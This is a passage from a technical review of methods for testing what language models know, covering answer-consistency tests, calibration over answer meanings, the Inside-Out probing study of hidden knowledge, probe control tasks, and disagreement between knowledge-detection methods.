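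With 100 answers split 45, 45 and 10, the third test picks out two answers and the fourth finds no significant difference between them, so the status is conflicting. A split of 60, 20 and 20 is classed as consistent because 60 is significantly more than 20, even though the model gives other answers 40% of the time.

The status also depends on the number of samples. With 100 samples, a split of 50, 40 and 10 counts as conflicting, because a lead of 50 to 40 could easily be chance. With 1,000 samples in the same proportions, the lead would be significant and the answers would count as consistent. Xiao and colleagues chose 100 because the results for one Llama model on one set of questions had stabilised by that number.

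KScope was applied to nine chat-tuned models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of questions, two of them medical. The models mostly gave one answer more often than any other, whether right or wrong, and in larger models of the same family that answer was more often right. When a model's responses were split between answers, the correct one was usually among them. Giving the models a text containing the evidence increased the share of consistent correct answers in every case.

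All the questions had a fixed set of three options, some of which GPT-4o had written. Using fixed options avoided both grouping errors and the problem of answers that never appear. KScope can in principle use groups of free answers, but Xiao and colleagues haven't tested this. Like ParaRel, the tests can't detect a guess that the model makes every time.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* to find out which facts a model lacked before supplying them. For each fact, they sampled ten answers and had GPT-5-mini judge which were equivalent to the correct one. They counted a fact as known if the correct answer was the most frequent, and used the share of correct answers as the model's confidence in the fact.

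As with ParaEval's distractors, the tester needs to group wrong answers by meaning as well as right ones. Suppose that, of ten sampled answers, four are correct and six give the same wrong answer in three different wordings, two of each. If the tester counts those wordings separately, the correct answer leads by four to two, even though the model gave the wrong answer more often. Ten samples are also too few to show reliably which of two answers is more probable when their probabilities are close. If a model's true probabilities are 45% for the right answer and 55% for one wrong answer, the right one will still come out ahead 26% of the time and tie 23% of the time.

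Close contests seem to have been uncommon, though. In the eight models that Feng and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's o4-mini, confidence was mostly near 1 for known facts and close to 0 for unknown ones. They conclude that a model either knows a fact with high confidence or is "clearly aware" that it doesn't. The second half doesn't follow, because confidence near 0 means only that the model rarely gave the right answer. It may have given the same wrong answer every time, such as the name of the previous prime minister, and shown no awareness of its mistake. Such repeated errors are likely for many of the Wikidata facts in the test, which had changed since the models' training.

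### Calibration over meanings

How well a group's probability indicates that its answer is true depends on the model's calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration over groups of answers with the same meaning. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and reduced each to a short standard form, using another language model or, for maths, a simple program. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was correct.

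They ran more than 650 tests on models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, two sets of maths problems, and SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they answered fewer questions correctly.

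This is surprising, because training rewards a base model only for predicting the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it as follows. Suppose that on some questions a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Making every wording of that answer slightly less probable on those questions would improve the model's predictions. Training should find such an easy improvement, but only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but they have only partial arguments that training finds them.

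The explanation predicts two exceptions, and the experiments found both. One is chat tuning, which often rewards good answers instead of accurate predictions. Chat-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same Mistral model. The base model and a version trained further to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained on people's or models' preferences between answers was much worse calibrated. This fits the explanation, because imitation still trains the model to predict text.

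The other exception is when a model reasons before answering. A model that works through a maths problem step by step usually can't predict its answer at the start. Base models that reasoned were underconfident on maths. On school-level problems, the largest group was almost always right but often held well under 100% of the answers. Chat-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on school-level problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. The models for which these predictions were most accurate were also the best calibrated.

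The same group share can therefore mean different things in different models. A base model that gives an answer 90% of the time is right on roughly 90% of such questions, but a chat-tuned model that does so may be right much less often. Feng and colleagues' models were chat-tuned or trained to reason, so some of the sharp split in the models' confidence may come from that training rather than from what they know.

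Calibration also depends on the set of questions. A base model can be calibrated on ordinary trivia and still be confidently wrong about a few popular misconceptions, because nearly all its other confident answers are right. If a tester asks only about those misconceptions, the same model will look badly overconfident.

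## Inside-Out and the ranking of correct above wrong answers

Calibration matters less if a tester uses only the order of the answers. An overconfident model may give the right answer a probability of 0.99 when 0.70 would be justified, but the right answer still ranks above every wrong one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) bases a definition of knowledge on this order and uses it to investigate whether models contain facts that they rarely or never express.

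### Knowledge as a share of pairs

For each question, the tester needs the equivalence class of the correct answer and a control class of plausible wrong answers of the same type. A scoring function gives every string a number. The tester pairs each correct string with each wrong one and counts the pairs in which the correct string scores higher:

K = (pairs with the correct string ahead) / (all pairs)

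The definition averages K over paraphrases of the question. A model has full knowledge of a fact, written K* = 1, if the correct string scores higher in every pair for every paraphrase. A scoring function that ranks strings at random has an average K of 50%.

In the earlier example about the most populous American city, the model gave "New York" a probability of 0.30, "New York City" 0.18, "NYC" 0.04, "Los Angeles" 0.12 and "LA" 0.01. These strings form six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer is more probable in every pair except "NYC" and "Los Angeles", so K is 5/6, or 83%, and K* is 0, even though the correct class as a whole is four times as probable as the wrong one.

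Every wording of the correct and wrong answers counts, but the tester doesn't add up their probabilities. The scores don't have to be probabilities, so Gekhman and colleagues can use the same measure for a model's outputs and its internal activations.

The drawback is that a wording the model almost never uses counts as much as its usual one, and a wrong answer with five wordings counts five times. A higher K also doesn't guarantee a better first choice. If a model ranks two correct and three wrong answers in the order right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, its K is 3/6. With the order wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, K rises to 4/6, but the top answer is now wrong. (The paper uses this example but divides by 10 instead of 6, apparently by mistake.)

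### Output scores and internal scores

Gekhman and colleagues tested three scores based on output probabilities. The first is the probability of the answer string, and the second is that probability normalised for length. For the third, called P(True), the tester shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct (A) or incorrect (B). The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

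The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The model reads the question and a proposed answer, and the probe uses the activations from one of the model's layers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The probe is linear, so it can only compute a weighted sum of those activations and convert it into a probability.

Inside-Out defines a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every possible output score, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers describe their result as a lower bound because a better internal score might reveal more knowledge. But the measured gap could also be too large, because nobody can test every possible output score, and a better one would shrink the gap.

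### The questions and the candidate answers

The questions ask who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. They left out capital cities, since there are only about 200 to guess from, and birthplaces, since both a city and a country could be right.

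Inside-Out tested chat-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, using one wording per question. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and added the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. For 64% of questions, the correct answer as worded in the source data was still missing, so the study added it by hand.

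Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers meant the same as the correct one. The researchers checked its judgments against 1,080 answers they had labelled themselves. Its precision ranged from 91% for manufacturers to 100% for record labels, and it missed almost no correct answers. Exact string matching would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, yet its accuracy was at least 98% because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1.

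Inside-Out trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. Each question supplied the model's correct answer and one wrong answer, sampled at a temperature of 2 to make mistakes more likely. No subject or object in the training questions appeared in the test questions.

### Why the model's own mistakes are hard to reject

About 8.2 billion people could be the answer to a question about somebody's spouse, but most names picked at random would be easy to reject. Sampling from the model instead finds wrong answers to which it gives high probability, which makes them an adversarial control class.

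One question is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores for the candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct? | String probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Volvo Buses" | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| "Volvo" | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| "BMW" | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
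| "BMW Group" | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| "BMW engines" | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| "Stellantis" | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

If the tester had compared only "Volvo" with "BMW engines", all three scores would have ranked them correctly. With "BMW" in the list, string probability fails. Adding up the probabilities of each class's wordings wouldn't help, since the wrong answers total about 0.76 and the correct ones about 0.01. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, which the definition counts as a failure.

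The probe ranks every pair correctly, so by this score Gemma has full knowledge of the fact. But the probe gives the best answer a probability below one half, so it would reject all six if used as a yes-or-no classifier. It also scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". K* = 1 means that the order is right, but the model may contain only weak evidence for the fact.

The choice of candidates puts string probability at a greater disadvantage than the other scores. A wrong answer is more likely to enter the list if its string probability is high, so the list leaves out many wrong answers that string probability would have ranked correctly. When a correct answer is added by hand, the model never produced it, and its string probability is usually low. P(True) and the probe are less affected, because the sampling doesn't select wrong answers by either of those scores.

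### The gap between the scores

The probe had a higher average K than any output score for all four relations in all three models. All 12 differences were statistically significant, and the same was true of K*. P(True) was always the best output score, so the gap is the difference between the probe and P(True). This makes the overall result more convincing, because the way the candidates were chosen mainly puts string probability at a disadvantage.

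On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best output score's. This is a relative difference, so a rise in K from 50% to 70% would count as 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, where P(True) did especially well. A smaller experiment on Qwen3 32B, with 200 samples per question, found a gap of 12.5%.

The researchers also used the scores to choose an answer from the 1,000 samples. Every row of the table except the first gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

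| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gap in K | 14% | 48% | 57% |
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Sample with the highest string probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Same, with the correct answer added if missing | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

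Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains the least from the probe, which yields only one more correct answer per 100 questions than picking the most probable token at each step. Gemma's probe must often rank the correct answer above many wrong ones but still below at least one. The gap in K is therefore a poor guide to how many more questions a model could answer. This comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest output score, so part of the small gain might be possible without looking inside the model.

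### Right answers that the model never produces

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to the samples for these questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in about one in six cases, or 9% of all questions. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

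Luck probably doesn't explain the result. If a list has 60 wrong answers and one correct one, random scores would put the correct one first less than 2% of the time. Some lists may have been much shorter, though, which would make this more likely.

A more serious problem is that the correct answer is a name from Wikidata, while the wrong answers are the model's own samples, some of which may be badly formed. The probe could favour the correct name only because it is well formed. To check this, a tester could add a false name from Wikidata to each list, such as the spouse of somebody else in the data. If the probe ranked the false names first nearly as often as the correct ones, the 9% would be evidence of neat formatting rather than knowledge.

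The paper gives a lower figure, 7.2%, for cases where the string probability is also below 1%. This extra condition should hardly matter, because an answer with a probability of at least 1% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about once in 23,000 questions. The figure may be lower because the paper's formula leaves out the probability of stopping, so the probability for "John Smith" would include that of "John Smith Jr."

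Even if the probe does recognise the fact, recognising it is different from recalling it. The probe reads the model's activations after the model has seen the answer, whereas sampling requires the model to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. P(True) also tests recognition, and their criteria for these cases don't require it to fail, so the model may readily accept some of the answers it never produced if asked whether they are correct.

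### Has the probe learned the task?

A probe, like a prompt tuned on training facts, can learn part of the task from its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb.

The control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 options. "Dog" might always count as a preposition and "run" as an adjective. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

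| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have done much of it by memorising words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4).

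*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. A program therefore does best on the control task by only memorising, so the task mainly measures the capacity to memorise words. Researchers still use the idea, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

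*Inside-Out* addresses memorisation by using different subjects and objects in training and testing, so memorising the training facts gives the probe no direct help with the test questions. Gekhman and colleagues don't run a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, which works because the same words appear in training and testing. Without that overlap, a probe trained on random labels for individual facts would presumably score about 50% on the test questions, whatever its capacity.

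The researchers also trained classifiers on the text alone, represented either by word counts or by the average of the model's input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token before any processing. They tested these on one correct and one incorrect answer per question. All six scored between 49% and 51%, although they had reached at least 95% on the training data. The probe scored 64%. The classifiers therefore learned nothing from the training text that helped with the test facts, and the probe must have used something the model added by processing the text.

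The probe may be detecting something other than a stored fact. For example, it could have learned to favour answers that share a word with the question, such as "Volvo Buses" for the Volvo B58. The researchers removed questions that contained the whole correct answer, but the Volvo question contains only part of it. The failure of classifiers based on word counts or averages doesn't rule out this shortcut, because they would have difficulty learning it for names they had never seen, whereas the model's own processing makes repeated words easy to detect.

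A control can also target a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning can restore a correct answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe might score well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, with an average lead in AUC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. An equivalent control for *Inside-Out* would compare right and wrong answers that share the same number of words with the question.

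### Better on average, but not on every question

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), which came before *Inside-Out*, compared probes with output probabilities on three sets of questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, SciQ has science questions (here with one right and one wrong option), and CREAK has true-or-false statements. The paper tested two base models, GPT2-XL from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021. It also combined the two methods by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and a dash means the combination didn't improve on the probe.

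| Questions | Model | Output probabilities | Probe | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons. On BoolQ, though, both methods scored about the same as always giving the more common answer, which is right about 62% of the time, so the differences there are little evidence of knowledge.

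The output was also right on many questions where the probe was wrong, which the averages don't show. On BoolQ and SciQ, this happened nearly as often as the reverse, so combining the two methods could help, most clearly for GPT-J on SciQ. If the probe had access to everything the model knows, adding the output probabilities would not help.

Liu and colleagues divided the disagreements in which the probe does better than the output into three kinds. In "confabulation", the output is confidently wrong while the probe is uncertain. In "heterogeneity", each method does better on a different group of questions. In "deception", a term they use without implying intention, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Only deception fits the idea that a model clearly contains the right answer but gives another. It was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

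Probes also have the advantage of learning from labelled examples, while the output scores use the model as it is. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output probabilities beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 on BoolQ. *Inside-Out* has the same imbalance, since its probe learned from 2,000 questions and P(True) from none. Some of the 40% gap may therefore come from the training examples.

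### Knowledge already present in the output

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (September 2026) argued in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the conclusions did. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

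A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUC of 0.887 without any probe, so the probe's AUC alone would overstate the model's hidden knowledge. This difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but "YES" always scored higher than "NO". Requiring a larger lead before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy to 81%. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's lead in AUC over the output shrank from 0.076 to 0.008.

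The same problem might explain part of the CREAK result. A model that gives "true" a higher probability than "false" for nearly every statement scores about 50%, even if the probability of "true" is higher for the statements that are true. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each experiment and thought better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK.

It can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, however, because K depends only on the order of the answers' scores, and a bias that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change that order. P(True) also ranks answers in the same order as the difference between the model's scores for A and B, so Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their probe with the kind of output score that Villuri and colleagues recommend.

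More relevantly, Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on new types of question. They also found that rough rules for marking answers as correct made probes look better than they were. They didn't rerun *Inside-Out*, whose text classifiers performed at chance and whose judge was accurate. But those classifiers used word counts and averaged embeddings, so features such as answer length or format are still worth testing.

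*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a probe on a model's own activations predicts the correctness of its answers better than probes on other models' activations do. Over the full test set, the model's own probe had no reliable advantage. A probe may therefore detect that an answer is correct without using anything specific to the model that gave it. This doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because several models may have learned it from similar training text. On factual questions where the models disagreed, the model's own probe did have an advantage, which suggests that its activations contain some factual information that the other models' activations lack.

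## Why different tests of the same model disagree

In the Volvo example, three scores gave three different results for whether one model knew one fact. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) examined how often this happens by comparing six methods that classify each multiple-choice question as known or unknown to a model.

| Method | The model counts as knowing the answer if … |
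|---|---|
| Token probability | it gives its chosen answer a probability above a cut-off |
| Stated confidence | it reports a confidence above a cut-off |
| Embedding | a classifier trained on its activations predicts that it knows |
| Self-reflection | it judges its own answer to be true |
| More information | it replies that it needs no more information |
| None of the above | it doesn't choose an added "none of the above" option |

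Zhao and colleagues fitted the cut-offs on 1,000 questions and tested the methods on another 1,000, for both MMLU and HellaSwag. The six models were instruction-tuned and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect what a model knows, such as inserting spaces, putting a typo in one word, shuffling the options, or adding an easy solved example like "What is 2+2?"

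### How to read the agreement figures

Shuffling the options cut one method's agreement with itself to 40%. This doesn't mean that 60% of the results changed. The measure starts with the overlap between the questions classed as known before and after the change:

overlap = (questions classed as known both times) / (questions classed as known at least once)

The tester computes the same overlap for the unknown questions and takes the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. Suppose a method classifies 80 of 100 questions as known with each of two prompts, and 70 questions are known with both. The overlap is 70/90 for known questions and 10/30 for unknown ones, so the harmonic mean is 47%, although 80 of the 100 questions kept their classification. A method that picked 80 questions at random each time would get about 19%.

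The 40% figure is for token probability with Mistral 7B on MMLU, where 75% of the questions kept their classification. Some of the changes came from the model. Among the questions classed as known both times, Mistral gave the same answer to only 66% after shuffling. A method that measures confidence in the chosen answer can reasonably give a different result when the model chooses a different answer. For token probability, the inconsistency probably comes from both the method and the model, although Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the methods rather than the models.

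The solved example caused a clearer failure of method. It included the question of whether the model needed more information, with the reply "No", which Mistral probably copied. The "more information" method's self-agreement fell to 4%, compared with 74% when the researchers only inserted spaces.

Agreement between two methods is a simpler measure, the share of questions they class the same way. The lowest figure was 7%, for Mistral on HellaSwag. Two coin tosses would agree half the time, so 7% means the methods gave nearly opposite results. One such pair was stated confidence and "none of the above".

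The methods probably disagree because they use different cut-offs for classing a question as known. Suppose two methods rank 100 questions in the same order, but one classes the top 3 as known and the other the top 96. They agree on only 7 questions, the top 3 and the bottom 4. Zhao and colleagues found that the fitting procedure sometimes produced cut-offs as extreme as 0.98, which rejects nearly every question, or 0.01, which accepts nearly all of them.

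Replacing extreme cut-offs with 0.5 raised the self-agreement of stated confidence on HellaSwag after shuffling from 5% to 48%, but the share of questions that kept their classification was 79% in both cases. The choice of cut-off can therefore change the main measure almost tenfold without changing the share of stable classifications.

Better cut-offs might not remove all the disagreement. Self-reflection agreed with the other methods on only about half of the MMLU questions for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Consistency didn't reliably improve with model size either. The "none of the above" method was most consistent with itself for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and less consistent for the 70-billion-parameter one.

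### Stable totals and unstable facts

An earlier study, *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict these results. It compared five groups of methods on eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families, and found all of them robust to paraphrase. The groups were trained probes, average token probability, stated confidence, the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether a statement is true or whether the model knows the answer, and agreement among sampled answers.

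Most of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. Mahaut and colleagues calculated how well each score separated true statements from false ones, or questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong, averaging over every possible cut-off instead of choosing one. They repeated this on ten sets of paraphrases. The results varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 3 percentage points for the most affected method.

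A method's overall score can stay the same while its individual results change. If a method classes 20 questions as unknown and is right about 10 of them, a new prompt could lead it to class 20 different questions as unknown and again be right about 10. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern. For Mistral on MMLU, self-reflection's overall score for detecting gaps in knowledge was 0.50 with both the original and the altered prompts, but the agreement between its results before and after shuffling was only 46%.

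Mahaut and colleagues also measured how much the trained probe's confidence in individual facts varied across about eight paraphrases of each. For many facts it hardly changed, but for others the standard deviation reached 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that means about half of the paraphrases scored near 0 and the other half near 1. In both studies, then, a method could look reliable overall and still be unreliable about a particular fact.

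Researchers disagree about the cause. Mahaut and colleagues treat the probe as reliable and conclude that the models had stored some facts in an unstable form. Zhao and colleagues assume that the models' knowledge stays fixed, so they conclude that the tests are unreliable. Neither study can show which explanation is right, because nobody knew which facts the models had stored. A better test would train a model on chosen facts, as Heinzerling and Inui did, and then compare the methods on those facts.

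Stability also means little if a method doesn't work, because a score at chance will usually stay there when the wording changes. When the task was to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, nearly all the methods except the trained probe scored close to chance or below it.

The study's poor results for string probability aren't evidence against the tests with control classes. For questions, Mahaut and colleagues used the average log-probability of the question's tokens, not the answer's. For statements, they ranked sentences about different subjects together, so a false statement in common words could score above a true one about an obscure person. They had made each false statement by changing the object of a true one, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China", so comparing the two versions directly would have controlled for the subject. The trained probe also had the advantage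 of learning from 54,000 labelled statements.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Some of the methods above ask the model to assess itself, while others read its probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches on knowledge of language. To read the probabilities, the tester gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether "are" is more probable than "is". To ask the model directly, the tester quotes the same words and adds, "What word is most likely to come next?"

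The second prompt also requires the model to understand the request, treat the quoted words as an example, and report a result that it would otherwise just produce. A model can fail at any of these steps even if it has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb.

Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence;
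- choosing the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview";
- judging whether a single sentence is good English;
- choosing the better of two sentences that differ in one point of grammar.

For each task, the study compared the direct measurement with three ways of asking the model. The direct measurement nearly always did best. One exception was that the larger GPT-3.5 models did relatively well at choosing between two last words for a sentence when the question came after it. The answers correlated less with the direct measurement when the task or the prompt was less like ordinary word prediction. Models that performed above chance did better at comparing two sentences than at judging one alone.

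Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about language doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. They compare this to linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Roni Katzir had argued that a language model's mistakes directly reflect its competence because, unlike a person, it can't use extra time or resources to correct them. Hu and Levy respond that giving a model solved examples, or room to reason before answering, can correct some of its mistakes.

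Auxiliary task demands may matter most for weak models, as *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues. It treats the direct measurement as the "ground truth" for word prediction because the models were trained on that task. The argument is weaker for facts, because predicting the next word of a text isn't the same task as stating what is true.

### What an output probability stands for

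Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that researchers often confuse three things a probability could describe. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time.

| What the probability describes | Example prompt | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| What people would write | "The coin landed on" | The share of such texts that continue with "heads" |
| The best response | "Predict the next toss." | "Heads" with a probability of 1 |
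| The event itself | "How likely is heads?" | The model writes "60%" |

The first number depends on what people choose to write as well as on the coin. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. The second number is 1 because always predicting heads is right 60% of the time, while predicting heads on a random 60% of tosses is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that gives the best response will therefore look certain even when it isn't.

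On this basis, they criticise Hu and Levy for assuming that a perfect model would give the same probabilities for both prompts about the keys. If "are" follows those words in 70% of texts, a perfect model should give it a probability of 0.7 when continuing the sentence, but close to 1 when asked to name the most likely word. A weak correlation between the two probabilities therefore needn't be a fault in the model.

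The criticism is fair for the correlations but not for accuracy. In both cases the more likely word should come first, so a model that answers perfectly would choose correctly at least as often as the direct measurement does. Most of the models chose correctly less often, so their answers failed to reflect their probabilities. The criticism also doesn't explain why models did worse at judging whether a sentence is good English.

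Wagner and Abend apply the same reasoning to calibration. If a model is meant to be right as often as possible, it should always give its best answer, and there is no reason for the probability of that answer to match its chance of being correct. They are therefore not surprised that researchers often report poor calibration, especially after instruction tuning.

Yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are usually well calibrated over meanings when they answer directly. Wagner and Abend's own framework suggests why, since it shows that the probability of a text can match the probability of an event if the writer saw the outcome and reports it faithfully. People who write out the answers to a quiz usually know them, so a base model that continues such a text is predicting what an informed person wrote. If it has not learned which answer is right, its best prediction is to spread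 probability over the likely ones. Preference tuning instead trains the model to give the response that people or a reward model rate highest.

Tuning can change the log-ratio between a correct class and a control class even if the model learns nothing new about the question. Suppose a base model gives the two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and tuning sharpens these to 0.99 and 0.01. The log-ratio rises from log 1.5, or 0.41, to log 99, or 4.60. *Inside-Out* uses only the order of the two classes, which stays the same.

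Wagner and Abend consider a stated probability the only common measurement meant to capture the probability of the event itself. However, stated confidence was unstable in Zhao and colleagues' study. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* treats the complete prompt as part of the measurement, including the instruction, the order and format of the information, and the permitted replies. On this view, two prompts make two different measurements, and the tester has to establish how their results relate before comparing them.

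### Are the numbers degrees of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that it will rain is fairly confident it will, which helps explain why they take an umbrella. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether language models have credences and whether the usual tests could measure them.

Keeling and Street first argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence generally mean it literally. They note that researchers attribute to models confidence in claims that have nothing to do with which token comes next, so the term is not just shorthand for token probabilities. They also argue that many of these researchers want honest models, and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. These researchers therefore want more than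 useful numbers that match how often a model is right.

The argument that models have credences is that credences might best explain what models can do. For example, a model that navigates a simulated environment by text commands and then describes it correctly may have internal states that represent how likely various layouts are. Probes add some support because they can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true.

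Keeling and Street conclude that credences in language models are plausible but unproven, because the evidence has other possible explanations. A model might solve the spatial task using only statistical patterns in language. A probe's success shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the model uses it as a belief. Keeling and Street note that a probe could also succeed if the model had something like desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a state that works like a belief might not come in degrees. A model's own statements about its confidence are weak evidence, because it learned to imitate people who make such statements.

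Keeling and Street also doubt the measurements. A stated confidence is a random sample from several the model could have given. Repeated sampling reduces this problem, but the sampling settings can distort the result, as they can for semantic entropy. For example, if two one-word answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.69 and 0.31. Keeling and Street suggest using the model's unmodified probabilities, but even then they see no established reason why the spread of answers should reflect credences.

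Another problem is that output probabilities apply to tokens, while credences apply to propositions. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings in an equivalence class partly solves this. But the sum, P(A|q), is still the probability that the model will give an answer with that meaning, which can differ from how likely the model takes the answer to be true, if it takes anything to be true at all.

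A score that predicts when a model will be right, across new wordings and related questions, is useful to a tester whether or not it measures a belief. The question of belief matters more for claims about honesty, because a model can misreport its confidence only if it has some.

### Chat tuning and refusals

Most tests that use answer classes assume that the model continues a text. A chat-tuned model instead replies to a user, which changes the probabilities in several ways.

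Wagner and Abend explain that, in the simplest case of preference tuning, the model gets the highest reward by putting all its probability on the single best response. In practice, the training also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier distribution, so some variety remains. The loss of variety can affect wordings as well as meanings. If tuning moves probability from "NYC" to "New York City", the total probability of the class stays the same, but a test that scores only "New York City" would show a false improvement in knowledge.

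Chat tuning can also change what a control prompt measures. Given only "The answer is:", a base model continues with some likely answer, but a chat-tuned model may respond with a request for the question, which leaves very little probability for any answer. PMI then divides by that small probability, which no longer measures how common the answer is.

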